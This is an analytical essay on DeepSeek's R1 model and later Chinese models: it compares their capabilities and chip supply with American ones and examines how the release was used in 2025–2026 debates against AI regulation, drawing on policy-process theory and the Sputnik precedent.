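Better evidence came in July 2026, when a purported transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors circulated on the Chinese internet. Fan and Li noted that Bloomberg had not verified it. They also reported that DeepSeek suspended a funding round, partly because online reports of Liang's comments had frustrated him. This makes it more likely that at least some of the transcript is genuine.

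In the transcript, Liang named a shortage of computing power as the main obstacle to Chinese laboratories catching up, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026). He put DeepSeek's capacity at the equivalent of roughly 20,000 H100s, much of it added in the previous two months, as Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reported. Training a model the size of the largest then available would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's far newer GB300 chips, or around 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s.

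If Liang's figure is right, DeepSeek had well under 20,000 H100-equivalents until the spring of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate for early 2025, even if High-Flyer was using some of those chips for trading. If the estimate was too high, DeepSeek had fewer chips than Amodei believed.

Liang said American laboratories had started earlier with "more capital and more cards", according to a partial translation of the transcript by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian business. But he attributed the gap in the later stages of training mainly to a lack of high-quality data labelled by people, which he said took time to produce and could not be hurried with money or chips.

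DeepSeek's prices also suggest a shortage of chips. Fortune (2026) reported that when DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, it expected to lower the price of the larger one, V4 Pro, once Huawei was making more Ascend 950s. The evidence that chip supply was holding DeepSeek back is therefore fairly strong for 2026, but thin for when it built R1.

### Computing power

Nothing about R1 suggested that China was catching up in computing power. DeepSeek's success with 2,048 chips showed how much a company could do without a huge data centre, but American companies could use the same methods on far more hardware. A few months later, the RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the more important American advantage was having many more chips, and better ones.

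Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they do this by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of the H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the size of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the site's cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

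China's difficulty is in making the chips. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory to supply data as fast as they can process it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computation from each gigabyte, for a total output advantage of roughly 200 to 1. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 to 1 but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to 9 to 1, leaving a total advantage of about 100 to 1. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) similarly concluded that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

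Chinese developers can also import chips, rent them abroad or smuggle them, so these ratios exaggerate the difference between the two countries. Stewart reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Amodei's figures imply a price of about $20,000 per chip, so $3 billion would buy about 150,000 chips of the H100's generation. That is more than Amodei thought would be easy to hide, but a small fraction of what the largest American companies own.

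### The models since R1

DeepSeek did not stay close to the American leaders. When R1 came out, it was three points behind o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By December 2025 the best Chinese model on the index, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, had 145.3 points and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0, so the gap had almost tripled. No Chinese model had yet passed o3, which was then eight months old.

The US government runs its own tests of AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. That November, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American models.

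CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It chose nine tests in five fields before seeing the results. Two of the tests were not public, so developers could not have trained their models on those questions. CAISI ran the model on servers it rented and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the setup worked.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
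| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | 71% | 32% |

V4 Pro came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics and science, where developers have had years to practise on similar questions. It did far worse on the two private tests and on computer security.

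To get a single measure, CAISI borrowed a method from the design of school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit all the results under this rule:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves task } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

On a rescaled measure of ability, V4 Pro had 800 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. On the tests that DeepSeek had selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind.

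V4 Pro was still good value. CAISI compared it on seven tests with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability. V4 Pro cost less on five of them, and the results ranged from 53% less to 41% more. Its price advantage was much smaller than R1's had been over o1, because American companies now sold cheap models too.

By the summer DeepSeek was no longer the leading Chinese developer. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released with open weights in June, performed about as well overall as an American model from six months earlier, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that it trailed only the two newest American models on one independent ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington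 think tank, said that China had caught up. But British and American government testers rated the model well below the latest leading models in computer security, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Score-based measures have generally shown a smaller gap. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. Such percentages can mislead. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7%, citing ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 from March 2026. Those ratings differ by 39 points, compared with 23 in February 2025, so the American lead had grown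 by this measure.

Most estimates of the delay in 2026 are between four and nine months. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. For computer security, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) ranked Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the delay could reach nine months, citing export controls and American efforts to stop distillation. The two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index that month, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were American.

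### Use abroad

R1's largest effect may have been to spread the use of Chinese models outside China, but this was hard to see in February 2025. DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American chart, which reflects recent downloads rather than lasting use. The open weights mattered more in the long run, because companies could build R1 into their own products without sending data to China or paying DeepSeek.

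By late 2026 American politicians were worried about this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American businesses across the economy were already using Chinese open-weight models, though much of that use was hard to track. It attributed the models' popularity to their low cost, the freedom to customise them and performance near that of the best models, and found that the United States had no competitive open alternative at the same price. The committee was arguing for new restrictions and spending, but its explanation is plausible. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, also warned that cheaper open models could undercut the American bet on the most advanced ones.

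### Which version of the claim was true?

By February 2025, a Chinese company had matched much of what the best publicly available American model could do, within a few months of that model's release. No Chinese developer had been able to do that a year earlier. The argument that the United States could count on a lead of several years in its models was wrong, and R1 was fair evidence against it.

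China was not about to catch up with the United States in every area of AI. The delay between American and Chinese models was at a low point in January 2025 , when a new training method was still in its early stages, much as Amodei argued. Anyone who treated that short delay as a trend would have forecast the rest of the year badly. People who inferred that chips no longer mattered made a larger mistake. DeepSeek had needed surprisingly few chips to follow OpenAI's lead, but this gave no reason to think it could take the lead without many more.

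## How did a cheap Chinese model become an argument against regulation?

American technology companies were citing China as a reason to avoid regulation years before DeepSeek released R1. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the country fall behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The website carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". California's governor vetoed the bill that September. R1 gave people who already held this view a vivid example, which they cited first on social media and, within three weeks, at the Paris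 summit.

### From Silicon Valley to Paris

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, praised R1 on 24 January 2025 as "a profound gift to the world". By the morning of 27 January he had also compared it to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). The comparison spread quickly, but Kenan Malik objected in the Observer, a British newspaper, that it revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek (column later republished in Malik, 2025, *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*). Andreessen had a financial interest in how Washington responded, because his firm invests in AI start-ups, which gain from light regulation and from free models to build on.

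On the evening of the stock market fall, President Trump told a meeting of House Republicans near Miami that R1 was a "wake-up call" for American industry, which had to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He also said it could be "very much a positive development" because companies might now get the same results for less money, The Hill's *Trump* reported. He promised to "unleash our tech companies", according to Townhall. When a reporter later asked whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, Trump said no, in an exchange that the Internet Governance Project (2025) published. Trump had announced Stargate the week before and wanted credit for an American AI boom, so he had good reason to present the Chinese success as a spur to his own programme.

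On 27 January, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that R1 showed the AI race would be "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI. He argued that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not."

Trump had revoked the order on 20 January, a week before the market reacted to R1, so Sacks was offering a new reason for a decision already made. He had a political interest in defending that decision, and possibly a financial one. Transformer describes him as an investor in several companies with large AI businesses, including Meta, Amazon and xAI. The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors conflicts of interest, reports that he also held a stake in the company that makes Nvidia's chips.

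Four days later, Alex Rampell of Andreessen Horowitz made the argument at greater length in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025). He claimed that Biden's policy had "ended up just limiting America's lead". He wrote that the country should embrace open innovation and encourage entrepreneurs with "low regulatory burdens" to win the AI race.

OpenAI made its version of the argument in Paris. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, briefed reporters just after Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" in his speech to the summit. According to the regulatory news service MLex, Lehane said that only the United States and "CCP-led China", a reference to the Chinese Communist Party, could build AI at scale, and he acknowledged DeepSeek's release. OpenAI described the contest as "democratic AI versus autocratic AI". Hersey (2025) reported in *Paris, where the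 world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* that the company also warned that Europe would not get investment in AI infrastructure until it overhauled its regulation.

OpenAI had this slogan before DeepSeek released R1. Lehane discussed it nearly three months earlier in Albergotti's *Sam Altman's political 'guru' on the US election* (2024). The company also had much to gain from it. In Brunswick Social Value Review's *A Race for the World* (2025), Lehane said that about $175 billion of infrastructure funding was waiting to go to projects backed by either the United States or China, which he called a "zero-sum game". Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane* (2025) reports that in March he argued that beating China was too important for copyright law to limit the data American developers could use. In an interview with Lehane that month, Axios (2025) observed that the top AI companies had moved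 from "begging for regulation" to explaining what they needed to beat China.

People can be right about something that also makes them money, so the argument has to be judged on its merits. Put together, these statements amount to four premises and a conclusion:

1. China is close behind the United States in AI.
2. Keeping the lead matters a great deal.
3. Safety rules slow developers enough to put the lead at risk.
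4. The rules bind American or other Western developers but not Chinese ones.

Therefore, Western governments should regulate AI less.

### Is the lead worth protecting?

The test results for R1 and o1 showed that the first premise was largely true of models. In a Fox News interview, *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, Sacks put the American lead at three to six months, which was a reasonable estimate.

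How much a lead of a few months matters depends on what AI becomes. On the most dramatic view, AI systems will eventually do most AI research themselves. The leading country's systems would then improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead would keep growing until that country could disable its rivals' defences. People who believe this have a reason to compete for even a month's lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine".

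People who hold the dominance doctrine also have a reason to worry about safety, because an AI system powerful enough to decide the balance of power could do enormous harm if its developers lost control of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts this loss of control among three dangers of racing. The others are that the United States might lose and that fear of losing might start a war. If the doctrine is right, delay and carelessness are both more dangerous, but the doctrine doesn't establish which matters more.

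Not all the American officials who wanted less regulation held this view. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea that human-level AI was imminent "a distraction", according to Transformer. For Sacks, winning the race means that the world runs on American technology. Price and availability matter more to that commercial goal than a few months' lead in test scores. Chinese models later gained many users abroad while they were still behind the best American ones.

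In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doubts that anyone can keep a lead in AI for long. He calls the policy of giving up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He points out that in 2024 the United States attracted $109 billion of private AI investment and China only $9.3 billion, yet American models lost most of their lead on Chatbot Arena in about a year. He attributes this to falling costs, published research and the movement of researchers between companies and countries. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, similarly argued that AI knowledge is "leaky", so a country that races ahead often speeds up its competitors too.

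The American lead grew again after February 2025, but only to several months. This weakens the argument against regulation, because a head start is worth less when China can easily catch up. A defender of the argument could answer that in a close contest even a short delay can change who is ahead. That is a good reason to avoid pointless delays, but a lead that can be lost within months is hardly lasting enough to justify giving up safety rules.

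### Which rules were slowing American developers?

In January 2025 no federal law required American developers to test a powerful model for safety or get permission before releasing it. Biden's order came closest, requiring companies to report very large training runs and give the government the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect such reports every quarter, but never completed it. Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, but it was not due to take effect until 2026. AI companies did have to obey general laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, but Sacks was not complaining about those.

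It is therefore hard to see what had "hamstrung" anyone. A company can write a report while it trains a model, and OpenAI released o1 and announced o3 while the order was in force. American developers faced almost no binding safety rules while Chinese developers closed most of the gap, so American safety regulation does not explain China's progress.

Rampell also misleadingly wrote that the order had sought to "bar open source as an alleged threat to national security". It had asked the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open models, and in July 2024 the department recommended monitoring them without restricting them.

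The premise is more plausible as a warning about future rules. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026, as states were passing their own laws, Sacks said 1,200 different state AI laws could make the country lose the race. Conflicting rules can waste a lot of effort, especially for small companies. But his forecast needs evidence of how much compliance costs, and R1 provided none.

Abiri argues that well-designed rules need not slow companies at all. Much of his evidence comes from other industries:

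- British financial companies that tested products under a regulator's supervision, in what is called a regulatory sandbox, raised 15% more funding.
- The median time that US regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992.
- A combined analysis of 58 studies supports the idea that environmental rules can encourage innovation.

These cases count against the claim that regulation always holds an industry back, but they are weaker evidence about AI. The drug figures, for example, show that a regulator can become faster, but companies would presumably be faster still with no review. Abiri acknowledges that bad rules do damage, citing American banking reforms that cost the industry more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. The third premise may be true of only some rules. It was false, or close to it, of the American rules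 in force when R1 came out.

### China's rules for generative AI

Sacks was wrong that China would "obviously not" restrict its own companies. Meyer (2025) corrected him the next day in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, noting that China had recently adopted extensive AI safety regulations.

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services, such as chatbots, that companies offer to the public in China. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government, and the services' answers must respect "core socialist values". DeepSeek had to meet these requirements to offer its chatbot in China. The measures exempt research and products that are not offered to the Chinese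 public, so they were much less of an obstacle to publishing R1's weights for developers abroad.

The rules did slow at least one company. Abiri reports that regulators held back Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese search company Baidu, for about six months while they completed its security assessment. Once the paperwork was standardised, most leading models passed within weeks, and by March 2025 companies had registered 346 services.

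China's government also adjusted the rules to help its industry. Before issuing the final measures, it dropped a plan to license every service in advance. It also removed a demand that all output be accurate, which no developer could have met. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Many of the requirements concern political content, which has little to do with the severe risks discussed at Bletchley Park.

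Even so, a company launching a chatbot in January 2025 faced more compulsory checks in China than in the United States. Sacks could more easily have defended the narrower claim that China was unlikely to copy Biden's reporting requirement, but that requirement burdened companies so little that the difference hardly mattered.

Rampell's essay also conflicts with the fourth premise. He blamed "Chinese regulatory overreach" and a restrictive business climate for the fall in new Chinese start-ups from 51,302 in 2018 to around 260 in 2024. He thought this gave America an edge. He was writing about business in general rather than AI safety. But if Chinese companies are more heavily regulated than American ones, the United States can't be losing its lead because only Americans have to follow rules.

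### Does it follow that governments should regulate less?

Even if all four premises were true, the argument would still have to show that the gain from moving faster outweighs the harm the rules would have prevented. Abiri thinks the harm is usually greater. He lists cyberattacks and disinformation as the nearest dangers, followed by biological weapons and eventually AI that people cannot control. If rivals can copy a new capability within months, a country that rushes to develop it without safeguards may soon face the same danger from abroad. When each side then cites the other's haste as a reason to drop more rules, the result is the "mutually assured deregulation" of his title.

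This is a good objection to abandoning safety rules in general. It is less useful for deciding whether to keep a particular rule, since some rules prevent very little harm for the trouble they cause. Biden's order was easy to obey and gave the government early information about powerful models. Nobody who cited R1 against the order explained why that information wasn't worth the effort of complying.

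### Other lessons from the same event

Others drew quite different conclusions from R1. Amodei accepted that China was close and that the lead mattered, but he wanted tighter controls on chip exports, which would slow China without removing any safety rules at home. Hersey reported that after the Paris summit, Amodei called for the next one to address both the risks of AI and the "need for democracies to keep the lead". Amodei's company, Anthropic, would also benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

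Andreessen and Rampell saw R1 as a case for open models. So did Itamar Friedman, chief executive of an Israeli coding start-up, who told Meyer that the US government should fund smaller companies and universities, since good research apparently no longer required huge clusters of chips. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, expected political pressure for more federal spending on AI research and infrastructure. Public spending was closer than deregulation to the American response to Sputnik, which Rampell himself described as an expensive government programme.

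Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Sacks. The London think tank, writing three days before the summit, took R1 as proof that developers could "do more with less". It argued that Britain and the European Union should take the lead on AI safety and work with institutes in other countries, as Washington was losing interest in international cooperation.

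Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, thought R1 had removed an objection to safety rules. Critics had long suspected that large AI companies asked for regulation because only they could afford to comply with it. Rampell repeated the charge when he accused Biden of allowing "regulatory capture by the biggest players". In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), Reich replied that the idea that safety advocacy is merely corporate protectionism "collapses in the face of DeepSeek's success".

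Reich did not explain his reasoning, but there is a good case for it. If a newcomer can match the leaders for a few million dollars in final training costs, the leaders are poorly protected from competition whatever the rules are. More developers will also have powerful models, so safety will depend on more than the conduct of two or three rich companies. But DeepSeek operates under Chinese law, so its success doesn't show whether strict American rules would have stopped a similar company in California.

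The reporting thresholds are better evidence of whether regulation favours incumbents. V3 was far below the threshold in Biden's order, so an American start-up training the same model would not have had to report it. At least in this case, the rule would have applied to the largest companies but not to the small challenger. Rules that apply to every developer could still favour incumbents.

### Restrictions on DeepSeek's app

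While Sacks was using DeepSeek to argue for fewer rules, other officials were enforcing existing ones against it. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where it stored the data and whether it trained its models on it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority rejected this answer, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

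Data protection regulators in Ireland, France and South Korea also asked DeepSeek for information. They were mainly concerned about privacy, since the company stated in its policy that it stored users' data in China.

Several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices, mostly for security reasons. Taiwan and Texas acted on 31 January, and Australia on 4 February. India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, according to a Reuters report of 5 February that Abiri cites. The ministry was evidently worried about confidential documents leaving its computers, whichever country the chatbot came from.

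These measures had limited reach, because they did not stop anyone from downloading R1's weights.

The device bans are compatible with race framing, since a government that wants to beat China may both loosen the rules on its own companies and shut out Chinese ones. The Italian order fits less well, because the Garante was treating a Chinese company much as it had treated an American one in 2023, when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT over similar privacy concerns. Regulators like these applied the law because a new chatbot had become popular, regardless of its price or test scores.

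### Is there a race at all?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, argued in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. Amadori and colleagues quote his reasoning that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, yet the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He adds that many of the people who promote it stand to profit, through investment or looser rules. He does think there is a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but mainly among American companies.

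In The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and that the country's leaders have not made AGI a national goal. The government has concentrated on getting businesses to use AI, hoping to raise growth. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state programme to build AGI would need. In 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear "bent on racing to superintelligence", but warned that American efforts to get there first could provoke it to start racing.

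Some evidence does support the idea of a race. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, and China's five-year plan of March 2026 includes a cautious line about exploring how to develop it. Abiri, who is just as critical of race rhetoric, believes that Chinese leaders use it too. He quotes a 2018 speech in which President Xi Jinping told officials to take "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Xi may have meant industrial self-reliance rather than AGI, and Abiri admits that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from its public statements. But American officials have some basis for reading such speeches as a challenge.

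The best reply to the critics is that China and the United States are competing, whatever anyone calls it. A Chinese model can win customers from American companies or help China's armed forces even if nobody in Beijing is aiming for AGI. In Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a former technology executive with 35 years' experience in China concedes that the competition and the risks are real, but criticises American strategy as incomplete. A writer published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes a similar view, seeing no finish line but expecting Chinese laboratories to stay close behind. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves accept that rivalry is inevitable for now.

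R1 showed that a Chinese company could compete with OpenAI, which supports this reply to the claim that the race is a fiction. But the reply does not justify opposing regulation. Countries compete in medicines and aircraft while regulating both, and whether a given rule is too burdensome depends on what it requires and whom it binds. The people who cited DeepSeek in early 2025 had little evidence on those points, and what they said about Chinese law was mostly wrong.

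## How can a changed position be told from a new argument for an old one?

Four days before the Paris summit, policymakers were "already finding their carefully crafted agenda upended" by DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek's Disruption* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank New America. If so, somebody must have changed a plan, but New America gave no example of a session the organisers dropped, a text they rewrote or a government that changed its mind. It advised the summit to promote "digital agency", which puts the needs of communities and individuals ahead of national control over technology. Akash Kapur, a New America fellow, had argued for this in 2024, so New America was using DeepSeek as a new reason for an old view.

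An "agenda" can mean an official programme or what people are talking about. The BBC's *World leaders set to vie for AI domination at Paris summit* kept the two apart, predicting that DeepSeek would be "a huge topic of conversation" alongside the official business. It is easy to show that people talked about DeepSeek, but proving that it changed the programme or a government's position requires comparing the later version with a dated earlier one.

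### Focusing events and policy windows

In a 1984 book, the American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments suddenly take up some issues and ignore others. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, summarises Kingdon's answer as three "streams" that usually run separately: problems that people want solved, policies that experts have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens for a short time, and a proposal has a chance of being taken up.

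Kingdon thought that proposals usually came before the problems. Advocates keep them ready, he wrote, "waiting for problems to float by to which they can attach their solutions" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*).

A focusing event, a sudden and widely noticed event that draws political attention to an issue, can open a window. Kingdon used the term for disasters and crises, for symbols that catch on, and for policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland is a political scientist who has studied such events since the 1990s. His conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) would limit the term to sudden, unexpected events that do harm. R1's release fits this narrower definition poorly, since it hurt nobody on the day and specialists had been watching DeepSeek for weeks. The market fall of 27 January fits better, because it caused large losses and the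 public heard about it at the same time as ministers.

DeepSeek's name also became a symbol in Kingdon's sense. His example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine. He believed such symbols catch on because people already half-believe what they stand for, and that they reinforce a change already under way more than they start one.

Birkland's early work emphasised how events teach policymakers, but he now considers that account incomplete, because an event can also give people who already have a policy the chance to push it. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, a package of new police and intelligence powers. The American right had wanted many of its provisions for years, and the official commission on the attacks did not report its findings until 2004, long after the law had passed. Birkland concludes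 that focusing events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but "do not by themselves create new politics and policies".

He also gives an example of an event getting credit for an earlier change. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that political support for the US nuclear power industry had collapsed by 1974, yet many people believe that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station ended the industry's growth.

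DeepSeek may still have dominated conversation in Paris. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed the main issues under discussion. But as Signé stresses, governments often discuss a proposal without adopting it. Birkland expects an event to set off a burst of competing explanations and proposals, most of which soon drop out. The summit opened three weeks after R1's release and two weeks after the crash, when nearly everyone was still drawing lessons from DeepSeek. Speeches from that fortnight are therefore weak evidence of what governments had decided.

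### Four tests

Four questions help to separate a changed position from a new argument:

1. Was the position on record before 20 January 2025?
2. Did a commitment change, or only the wording?
3. Did the government do something costly that it had not planned?
4. Does another event explain the change just as well?

Political scientists call this sort of work process tracing. They test explanations of a single case against detailed evidence about what happened and in what order. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) sorts evidence by how much it can prove. An explanation has to pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing does not confirm it. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town that day, but so were many innocent people. Passing a "smoking-gun test" confirms an explanation, while failing one only weakens it.

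Checking whether a government's position was on record before 20 January is a hoop test, which can rule out R1 as the position's source but cannot confirm it. If the government had already committed itself, R1 did not create the position, though it may have made the government firmer or helped it defeat opponents. If nothing was on record, R1 is only a possible cause, because governments make many plans in private and may have settled on the position earlier.

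Commitments are easier to compare than speeches, because a signature, law, budget or withdrawn bill can be checked against what the government had promised before. A difference proves that the position changed, but not why. If only the wording is different, R1 has so far been used only as a new argument for the old position. That can still matter later, since a better argument sometimes wins the votes for a new law.

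The sacrifices a government made for a position are a sign of how serious it was. Any minister can mention DeepSeek in a speech without giving anything up, whereas spending public money, dropping a law or quarrelling with an ally requires a sacrifice. That sacrifice counts as evidence only if it wasn't already planned before DeepSeek's January releases. Leaders like to save good news for a summit, and an investment announced in February may have taken most of the previous year to negotiate. The test can also miss real changes that require little sacrifice, such as refusing to sign a non-binding statement.

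If another event would have produced the same change, R1 isn't needed to explain it, though R1 may still have had an effect. In a note added to his article in 2019, Collier cites the political scientist Sherry Zaks, who showed that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. For instance, a new government might already intend to drop a rule but do it sooner because of R1.

Even if a government passed all four tests, some doubt would remain. The closest thing to proof would be a dated instruction to negotiators that changed their orders and gave R1 as the reason. Governments rarely publish such documents within a few years, so most of the evidence for Paris is public statements, and the conclusions have to be cautious.

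### Three events in two days

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the day of Trump's inauguration, and the Stargate announcement followed a day later. Any comparison of policy before and after 20 January therefore includes the effects of all three events.

Because the United States changed governments, the Trump administration's position is more fairly compared with what Trump and his advisers had promised before taking office than with President Biden's policy. Other governments kept the same leaders, but a new American president also gave them a reason to reconsider their positions, whether or not they cared about R1.

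Dates help a little in judging whether a government was responding to R1. Decisions made in the first few days after its release are unlikely to have been responses, because few politicians had noticed the model yet. After the market fell a week later, on 27 January, dates alone aren't enough to tell whether R1 or something else caused a decision.

Comparing countries helps more, because news of R1 reached every government at about the same time but only the United States had a new president. If American policy changed and nobody else's did, the election is the more likely cause. If governments with little to gain or lose from Washington also changed policy in the same direction, R1 becomes a more plausible cause.

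Events that happen close together can also strengthen each other's effect. Birkland recalls that when Kingdon interviewed transport experts over several years, every mention of aviation accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision in San Diego and a crash in Chicago only months apart. One crash might have looked like bad luck. Stargate and R1 may have reinforced each other in a similar way, since a cheap Chinese model was bigger news a week after American companies had promised to spend $500 billion. If so, it may be impossible to say how much of the effect came from each event.

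### Trying the tests on Sputnik

Andreessen and many others compared R1 to Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. Sputnik is a good case for trying the tests because historians can read the American government's minutes and private letters from the time.

President Dwight Eisenhower maintained that the United States had never been in a race to launch a satellite. The United States and the Soviet Union had both promised one for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Five days after Sputnik's launch, Eisenhower told reporters that it did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota" (Eisenhower, 1957, *The President's News Conference*).

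His government's earlier conduct supports Eisenhower's claim, though a president under attack might well have said the same anyway. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of the book *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), describes an army rocket that reached an altitude of 682 miles in September 1956, high enough to launch a satellite. Officials had warned its designer, Wernher von Braun, not to put one on board, which they would hardly have done if the aim had been to be first.

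In private, the administration even saw an advantage in Sputnik. No country had protested when it passed overhead, which made it easier for the United States to send up the spy satellites it was already developing. The Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", said Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, according to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*. (*Sputnik and the Race for Space* attributes the remark to Eisenhower.)

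The creation of NASA is the clearest case of a changed position. On 4 February 1958 Eisenhower still wanted to leave space to the Defense Department, and told Republican leaders, "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" But members of Congress were proposing their own space agencies, and his scientific advisers favoured a civilian one. He asked Congress to create NASA on 2 April and signed the law on 29 July. This counts as a change because he had opposed the idea on record, the commitment was new, and it is hard to think of an event other than Sputnik that would have led to it so quickly. Even so, his advisers built NASA out of an aeronautics agency that had existed since 1915.

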